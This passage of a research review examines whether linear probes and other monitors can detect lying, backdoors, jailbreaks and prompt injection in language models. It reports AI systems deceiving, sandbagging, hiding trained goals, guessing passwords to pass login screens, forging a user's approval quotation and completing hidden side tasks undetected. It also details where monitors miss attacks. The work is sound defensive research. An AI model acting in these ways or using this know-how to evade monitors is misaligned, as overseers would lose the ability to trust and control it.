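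A lie about knowledge requires the model to know the answer, so Al Zami and colleagues also looked for a direction that marks knowledge:

1. Write 60 questions that the model can certainly answer and 60 that nobody can, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places.
2. Put the same denial after every question, so that the reply's wording is constant.
3. Average the model's vectors for each group and subtract the average for the unanswerable questions from the average for the others.

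On the replies with identical wording, this knowledge direction scored 0.793 in Llama and 0.840 in Mistral, above the random range in both. It barely exceeded the range in Qwen (0.602 against 0.584) and did not exceed it in Gemma, though the Gemma test had only 34 lies.

These results suggest that some models carry a linear signal of whether they know an answer while denying it. They don't prove it, because the lies and honest denials followed different questions. Among the 120 questions used to build the direction, the two groups differed in topic and form, and a text classifier could tell them apart 95% of the time. The direction also did not transfer reliably to another kind of denial. On models trained to hide the user's gender, it scored just above the random range in Llama (0.861 against 0.824) but slightly below chance in Mistral.

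### Choosing directions that transfer

A probe may rely on features that don't transfer even when the same data contains better ones. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) trained a probe for Llama-3.1-8B on role-play lies and tested it on concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance. It described the training vectors by their 100 principal components, the perpendicular directions along which they vary most.

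The researchers used labelled examples of the new kind of lie to choose components, adding one at a time and keeping those that helped most. Each probe's weights still came only from the role-play data. About 15 components were enough to raise the AUROC for a report about insider trading from 0.706 to 0.929, and about 14 raised it for underperformance from 0.606 to 0.832. Most of the components that the original probe weighted most heavily were not among the useful ones.

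This method requires examples of the new lies, which a monitor's designer usually won't have. Yoo and Skapars therefore gave another language model the training examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, and asked it to describe how they differed and judge whether that difference would apply elsewhere. A probe using the 19 top-rated components achieved 78% of the possible improvement for the insider-trading report and 25% for underperformance. The study covers only one model and one training set, but it shows that a probe can fail on a new kind of lie even when its training data contain directions that would have worked.

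### Labels that can't separate truth from the expected answer

In some training sets, the correct label and a misleading one agree on every example, so no method of choosing features can show which one the probe has learned. Jayabahu studied this with a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival.

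| Listener | True bit | Answer the game requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies. The true bit and the required answer are identical there, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. With rivals the two are always opposite, which reverses the ranking, so

AUROC for the required answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

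Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing a game with allies and rivals until it answered every rival falsely. At the final layer, a truth probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same vectors. The model therefore still represented the truth linearly, but the first probe had tracked the answer the model was required to give.

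A past-tense probe trained only on regular verbs has the same problem, because for those verbs "is in the past tense" and "ends in *-ed*" give the same labels.

Separating the labels may not account for the whole improvement, because the second probe also had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies to rivals. The prompt stated the secret bit, so the probe may have detected information copied from the prompt rather than anything the model had worked out.

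To address the second problem, Jayabahu had an instructed version of the model infer the bit by comparing two quantities. The probe trained on both listeners stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas it could decode a stated bit by layer 4. This delay suggests the probe was decoding the result of a computation. But none of the models tested on this version reliably lied to rivals, so the test did not reproduce the main result.

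Ambiguous labels don't always make a probe follow the wrong feature. Two other models gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and probes trained only on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 for these models.

Retraining a probe for each condition can also create misleading differences between conditions. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B several instructions to deceive rivals and, for each one, trained a new probe on conversations with allies. Under one instruction, the new probe scored 0.080 on conversations with rivals. A probe trained under another instruction scored 0.986 on the same conversations without retraining, although both probes were perfect on allies. A researcher who saw only the first score might have concluded that the instruction had changed how the model represented truth.

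Low scores on Liars' Bench could have a similar cause. Moustafa and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.12 to 0.19 for nearly all their probes on denials of hazardous knowledge, and conclude that the model represents these lies in the opposite way to fabrications. The evidence doesn't establish this, because a probe that scores denials as honest would give the same result however the model represents these lies.

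### Models that may not be lying

A probe for lies should not respond if the model believes what it says. This matters particularly for model organisms, because researchers often train them to deny something without checking that they believe the denial is false. A model trained to deny that it underperforms may have learned only to produce the denial, without believing it is false.

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. They also checked some of the labels in Liars' Bench. In its data set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, another model disagreed with 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" labels. Even a perfect detector would score badly on labels with that many errors.

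They then trained 13 organisms of their own from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. These models reason in writing before they answer, and the researchers kept only the responses in which that reasoning showed clear signs of the hidden belief. One organism believes that the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. When translating a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it used the feminine forms *allée* and *contente*. On tasks like this, which were not in the training data, the organisms based on the newer Qwen model acted on the gender they had been trained to assume 78% of the time.

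Detectors did much worse on these organisms than on models that a prompt had told to lie:

| Detector | Median balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Median balanced accuracy, trained organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe read after "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
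| Classifier based on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe's balanced accuracy was close to chance, but it still ranked many lies correctly (AUROC 0.75). A language model that read the organisms' written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favours the language model, because the researchers had used that reasoning to verify the organisms' beliefs.

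For comparison with the organisms trained to hide the user's gender, Cooney and colleagues also tested a model without that training, using a prompt that described the same behaviour. The probe read after "Did you lie?" had an AUROC of at least 0.9 on the prompted model, so its drop on the trained organisms probably came from the training rather than the kind of lie. The other probe did poorly on both the trained and prompted models, so it had trouble with this kind of lie even without the training.

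Hollinsworth and colleagues later got much better results on seven of these types of organism and one of their own. They asked each model about goals it had and goals it didn't, and tested whether a probe could separate false denials from true ones. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight organisms, and 0.81 and 0.83 for the two that hide the user's gender.

Larger and more varied training data may explain part of this improvement, but the test also differed. It included only lies that a monitor could recognise from the model's written reasoning, although the researchers removed that reasoning before using the probe. A much simpler measure did about as well as the probe. The researchers asked the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. This measure had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the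 probe.

The probe's AUROC was only 0.63 on the remaining model organism, which underperforms on mathematics questions in English. It rose to 0.93 after the researchers showed the model an example of its own underperformance. They suggest that the model may not believe it has the hidden goal until it sees such an example. If so, the model was not lying before then, and the low score doesn't show that the probe missed lies.

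Their own model organism steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, and denies doing so, when the system prompt says that the user is a business customer. For other users it behaves normally. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers but flagged only 2% of the same denials to other users. The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different character for the other users, one that doesn't believe it has the goal. If so, there would be no lie to detect in an audit that never mentioned a business customer.

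### Failures that would suggest exception-like encoding

A probe's failure supports exception-like encoding only if the model was actually lying and the probe had a fair chance to learn something more general. The table applies this test to the kinds of failure above. The judgements are inferences, because none of these studies was designed to distinguish rules from exceptions.

| Result | Is it evidence of exception-like encoding? |
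|---|---|
| The probe raises few alarms, but its AUROC is high. | No. The threshold doesn't suit the new data. |
| The AUROC is far below 0.5. | Not by itself. The probe may have followed the expected answer or the wording. |
| The probe fails on a model whose beliefs nobody has checked. | No. The model may not be lying. |
| Linear probes fail on new kinds of lie, but a non-linear probe succeeds. | No. The code is general but not linear. |
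| A probe trained on one kind of lie fails on another. | Weakly. The two kinds may have different codes, or the probe may have learned a correlated feature. |
| After training on many kinds of lie with correlated features removed, the probe still fails on each new kind until it has examples of that kind. | Yes. |

Researchers could test how lying is encoded by training probes on two, four, eight and sixteen kinds of lie and testing each probe on kinds left out of its training. If lying is regular, results on the left-out kinds should improve as the number of training kinds grows. If each kind is an exception, adding one should improve results only for that kind. If lying is quasi-regular, adding a kind should also improve results for similar kinds, as the groups of probes in Natarajan and colleagues' study suggest.

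Each training set would need the same number of examples, so that only their variety differs. Researchers would also have to reserve whole scenarios for testing and verify that the model held the relevant belief in the same context as the lie. Even a clear result would describe only the model's internal vectors. To learn whether different lies also depend on separate weights, researchers would have to remove the weights involved in one kind of lie and check whether the model could still produce the other kinds.

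## Choosing a monitor for each kind of encoding

The test proposed for lies trains probes on some kinds of lie and tests them on others. The same approach can help a developer decide which monitor to build for any behaviour. Depending on the result, the developer might use one probe, several probes, or methods that don't need a shared internal state.

### A decision procedure

This procedure is an inference from the studies of word forms, facts and lies, and nobody has tested it as a whole:

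1. Collect verified examples of as many kinds of the behaviour as possible, along with harmless conversations that resemble them.
2. Train a linear probe on all the kinds except one, and test it on the one left out. Repeat this for every kind, and do the same with a non-linear probe.
3. Train a simple classifier on the text alone. If it does as well as the probe, the probe may be detecting wording or topic, so improve the data and start again.
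4. Choose a monitor:
   - If the probe works on every kind left out of its training, use one probe. If only the non-linear probe does, use that.
   - If the probe works on a new kind only when its training included a similar one, use several probes and state what each covers.
   - If the probe fails on every new kind until it has examples of that kind, or if there are too few examples to run the test, search for triggers, audit the training data, and read the model's outputs and written reasoning.
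5. Set the alarm threshold on ordinary traffic and calculate how many alarms to expect.
6. Repeat the test whenever the model changes.

The procedure leaves out one of the four questions about encoding, whether items share weights, because a probe needs only a shared internal state. A backdoor can therefore require both a probe to detect the misbehaviour and a trigger search to find examples for testing the probe.

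| Method | Strength | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One probe | It can check every conversation as it happens. | Almost no computing, but varied and correctly labelled examples | It misses a new kind of case without any sign that it has done so. |
| Several probes | Each can catch more cases of its own kind. | Examples of every kind, and more false alarms | A case falls outside every probe's scope. |
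| Trigger search | It can find a backdoor before anyone uses it. | Access to the weights and many test runs | It misses triggers of a form it wasn't designed to find. |
| Training data audit | It can remove the cause of the behaviour. | Reading or classifying very large amounts of data | It misses behaviour that the model inferred from harmless-looking examples. |
| Reading outputs and reasoning | It can find behaviour that nobody had thought to look for. | A second language model, and people to check what it finds | It misses anything that the model doesn't write down. |

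With several probes, false alarms add up. If 16 probes each flag 1% of honest conversations and make their mistakes independently, together they flag

1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 15%

To keep the total at 1%, each probe could flag only about 0.06%, and at that stricter threshold it would miss more lies. Developers also have to test which kinds of deception a probe detects instead of assuming this from its training data, since Natarajan and colleagues' probes were often not the best at detecting the type of deception they were trained on.

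### False alarms when deception is rare

Suppose a model has a million conversations and deceives the user in 100 of them. A probe catches 47% of the deceptive conversations and flags 1% of the honest ones:

- True alarms: 100 × 0.47 = 47
- False alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

The probe catches 47 of the 100 deceptive conversations, and only about one in 214 of its alarms is real. If a person needs five minutes to check each alarm, finding those 47 takes about 840 hours.

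In general, if *p* is the share of conversations that are deceptive, *c* the share of those that the probe catches, and *f* the share of honest conversations that it flags, then

share of alarms that are real = *pc* / [*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

If 1% of the conversations were deceptive, about a third of the same probe's alarms would be real. The probe could therefore be useful in a test designed to provoke deception but almost useless on its own for ordinary traffic. At the original rate of 100 deceptive conversations in a million, it would have to flag only about one in 21,000 honest conversations for half its alarms to be real.

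A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose a language model reads the 10,046 flagged conversations, confirms 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms. About 42 real cases and 100 false alarms remain, and the language model has read only 1% of the traffic. It can't recover the 53 cases the probe missed, and it will help less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the probe.

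### Probes in Gemini

Google and Anthropic both combine probes with language models in this way, but mainly to detect misuse by users, not deception by the model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers tested these on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the results informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

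Long prompts caused the most trouble. The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average. If a 900,000-token prompt contains a 100-token attack whose tokens each score 5, and every other token scores −1, the average is still about −1. The researchers therefore averaged over windows of ten tokens and kept the highest result, which in this example is 5.

Judging a prompt by its highest score can cause false alarms on long harmless prompts, because they have many chances to produce one high score. A linear probe that kept the highest value of a running average missed 1.7% of attacks in long prompts, but it flagged 13.6% of long harmless ones. The probe the researchers selected avoids most of these false alarms. It passes each vector through a small non-linear network and weights some tokens in each window more heavily than others, so it is not linear.

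| Test | Averaging linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short coding requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms on long harmless prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Missed attacks in short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
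| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed attacks that another model had rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe detects known jailbreaks well but misses more than 40% of attacks hidden in stories, so a probe needs a stated scope that lists the kinds of attack it detects reliably. These results come from test sets, and the rates in live traffic may differ.

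The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model classifier. But a false alarm rate of 0.7% would mean 7,000 false alarms per million ordinary requests. Kramár and colleagues therefore also tested a combination that uses the probe's result when its score is very low or very high, and sends the other cases to Gemini. With 8% of cases sent to Gemini, the combination had a lower overall error than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide.

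### Anthropic's classifiers

In early work at Anthropic, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that a linear probe detected jailbreaks about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. A later system, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5, looks for attempts to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It works as follows:

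1. As the model writes, a linear probe reads the vectors from every layer at each token.
2. The system smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd token doesn't raise an alarm.
3. If the smoothed score exceeds a threshold, a separate classifier based on a small Claude model reads the conversation.
4. The system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's score, and blocks the response if the total is too high.

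Training such a probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole conversation, and a harmful conversation may begin harmlessly. The researchers dealt with this by giving the error at token *t* the weight

exp(*z*ₜ) / [exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + …]

where *z* is the smoothed score. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless then count for little, so training doesn't push the probe to flag the harmless opening.

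The probe needs negligible compute. For a model with 46 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, it needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small language model with four billion parameters needs about eight billion.

In a month of analysing live traffic without blocking anything, the probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. The system used about a fortieth of the computing needed to run a single large classifier on all the traffic. According to Anthropic, this protection adds about 1% to the computing needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the first version of its classifiers.

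The company also paid people to attack the system. In about 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours, they found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. That is 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the previous generation. But because the new rate is based on a single vulnerability, its 95% confidence interval extends to about 0.028, so these figures alone don't establish that the new system is harder to break.

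There is better evidence that a probe and a language model work well together. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores on jailbreak attempts correlated less with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. A two-stage monitor needs checks that make different mistakes, because the second check can then remove more of the first one's false alarms.

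### Persistent attackers

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes a similar two-stage system for detecting cyberattacks. It also gives results for probes that detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads.

In one test, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The probes lowered the share of successful attempts against Fable 5.1 from 56.9% to 12.8%, but the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded fell only from 38 to 36. A probe that stops most attacks may therefore only delay an attacker who can keep trying. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually have fewer attempts and can't practise on the same scenarios.

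Developers should also check what happens after a safeguard flags a request. In the same test, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the requests that the cyberattack safeguard flagged. Without the prompt injection probes, every successful attack was on a response from the older model, and none was on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

### Looking for item-specific behaviour

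If a behaviour has no shared pattern, a developer can search for its triggers, for example by comparing the model's weights or activations with those of a clean copy. The developer can also look for the cause in the training data or the effect in the model's output.

Anthropic found one such cause while training Mythos 5.1. Some computer-use tasks began at a login screen without giving the model a password. Training rewarded attempts that got past the screen by guessing common passwords. In a new test, all the Claude models tried to guess login details every time. Anthropic then audited all its computer-use tasks, found that about half either rewarded such tricks or left room for them, and removed those tasks from future training. Earlier checks had missed the problem partly because they used weaker models that couldn't find the tricks.

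Password guessing spread to new tasks, so it wasn't a memorised exception like *went*. A narrow behaviour would be harder to find by audit because it may come from as few documents as the 250 poisoned ones in Souly and colleagues' study. An audit can also fail when no single example looks suspicious, as with the backdoor that a model inferred from the *Terminator* films.

Reading outputs can reveal behaviour that nobody predicted. Anthropic uses a language model to review its staff's use of Claude after the fact. In one case, Fable 5.1 needed the user's approval to delete something and supplied a quotation the user had never written. This and other attempts to get round safety checks appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the completions reviewed. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* describes a faster monitor, a classifier that looks for attempts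 to escape a test environment. If it detects one, the system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

Such monitors may work less well on more capable models. In the LinuxArena test, Mythos 5.1 completed hidden side tasks undetected 22% of the time when it didn't reason in writing first and 13.9% when it did. It also controls the content of its written reasoning better than most earlier Claude models, which Anthropic considers weak evidence that this reasoning may become harder to monitor.

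A model's written reasoning can mislead investigators even if the model isn't trying to hide anything. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic first based its explanation of several incidents on what the models had written about their beliefs. Anthropic revised that explanation after rerunning parts of the transcripts and examining the models' activations, and said it should not have relied on the written reasoning alone. A probe can therefore be a useful check on written reasoning even when it isn't accurate enough to be the main monitor.

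### When a silent probe is evidence of safety

How much we learn when a probe flags nothing depends on how often it flags real problems. The probe in the earlier example leaves 53% of deceptive conversations and 99% of honest ones unflagged, so the absence of a flag multiplies the odds of deception by 0.53/0.99, or about 0.54. An initial 10% chance that a conversation is deceptive would fall only to 5.6%.

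If the probe flagged 99% of deceptive conversations, the chance that an unflagged conversation was deceptive would fall from 10% to about 0.1%. But if the model lied in a way the probe couldn't detect, the probe would flag lies about as rarely as honest answers, and the chance would stay at about 10%. A thousand readings without a flag wouldn't lower it either, because the probe would miss every lie for the same reason.

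A probe can also flag nothing because the behaviour hasn't been triggered. Anthropic's defection probe correctly did not flag ordinary prompts to a sleeper agent, but that didn't show that the model had no backdoor.

The monitor may not be running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers were not active on the contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. To detect such faults, a developer can regularly insert known bad cases and check that they raise an alarm. If they do, the absence of alarms on other conversations is reasonable evidence against the kinds of behaviour that the inserted cases represent.

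### What 10,000 clean tests show

Tests without any bad behaviour can limit how common it is. If a model misbehaves on a share *p* of inputs, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For 10,000 tests,

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives *p* ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%. A useful approximation is 3/*n*. Even at this bound, a million conversations could include 300 bad ones.

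The calculation assumes that the tests would reveal any misbehaviour. If the only detector is a probe that catches 47% of cases, the bound rises to 0.03%/0.47, or about 0.064%. It also assumes that the tests are independent. If the 10,000 prompts are variations on 100 scenarios, and the model responds in the same way to every variation, there are effectively only 100 tests and the bound is about 3%.

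The bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. If a backdoor's trigger occurs in one ordinary prompt in a million, 10,000 random prompts have about a 1% chance of including it, so a clean result is almost certain whether or not the backdoor exists. Someone who knows the trigger can set off the behaviour every time. Anthropic acknowledges a related problem with its automated audits, since some behaviours are too rare to characterise well with any feasible number of tests.

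For at least half of a probe's alarms to be real, its false alarm rate must be no higher than one in 21,000. By the same approximation, a developer would need about 64,000 honest conversations with no false alarms to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below this.

### From open models to the strongest current ones

Most of the evidence on how models encode lies comes from open models with up to about 70 billion parameters, but some conclusions apply to models of any size. With fixed error rates, a larger share of a monitor's alarms will be false when deception is rarer. If every lie in a probe's training data has the same wording, the probe can learn the wording instead of the deception.

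Gemini and Claude use probes, which shows that detecting harmful requests from activations also works in leading commercial models. But the published error rates already come from older models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced newer versions in November, only about two months after the system card for 5.1.

Numbers such as the best layer, the alarm threshold or the AUROC don't carry over reliably from one model to another. Cooney and colleagues found that such numbers can differ even between two closely related Qwen models, so a developer should measure them again for every new model.

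Whether lies are encoded in the same way is hardest to determine in the strongest models. Like GPT-OSS-20B, these models can change a decision while reasoning, after a probe has run on the prompt. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5.1's activations also found signs that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested without saying so. A probe trained on lies from tests might partly detect that recognition and so do worse in real use.

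Searching for item-specific behaviour may also matter more in the strongest models if they retain rare exceptions, as the larger networks did in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

Outside researchers usually can't settle these questions because they can't read the activations of closed models. A developer could settle them by training copies of a current model to lie and then applying the decision procedure to those copies.
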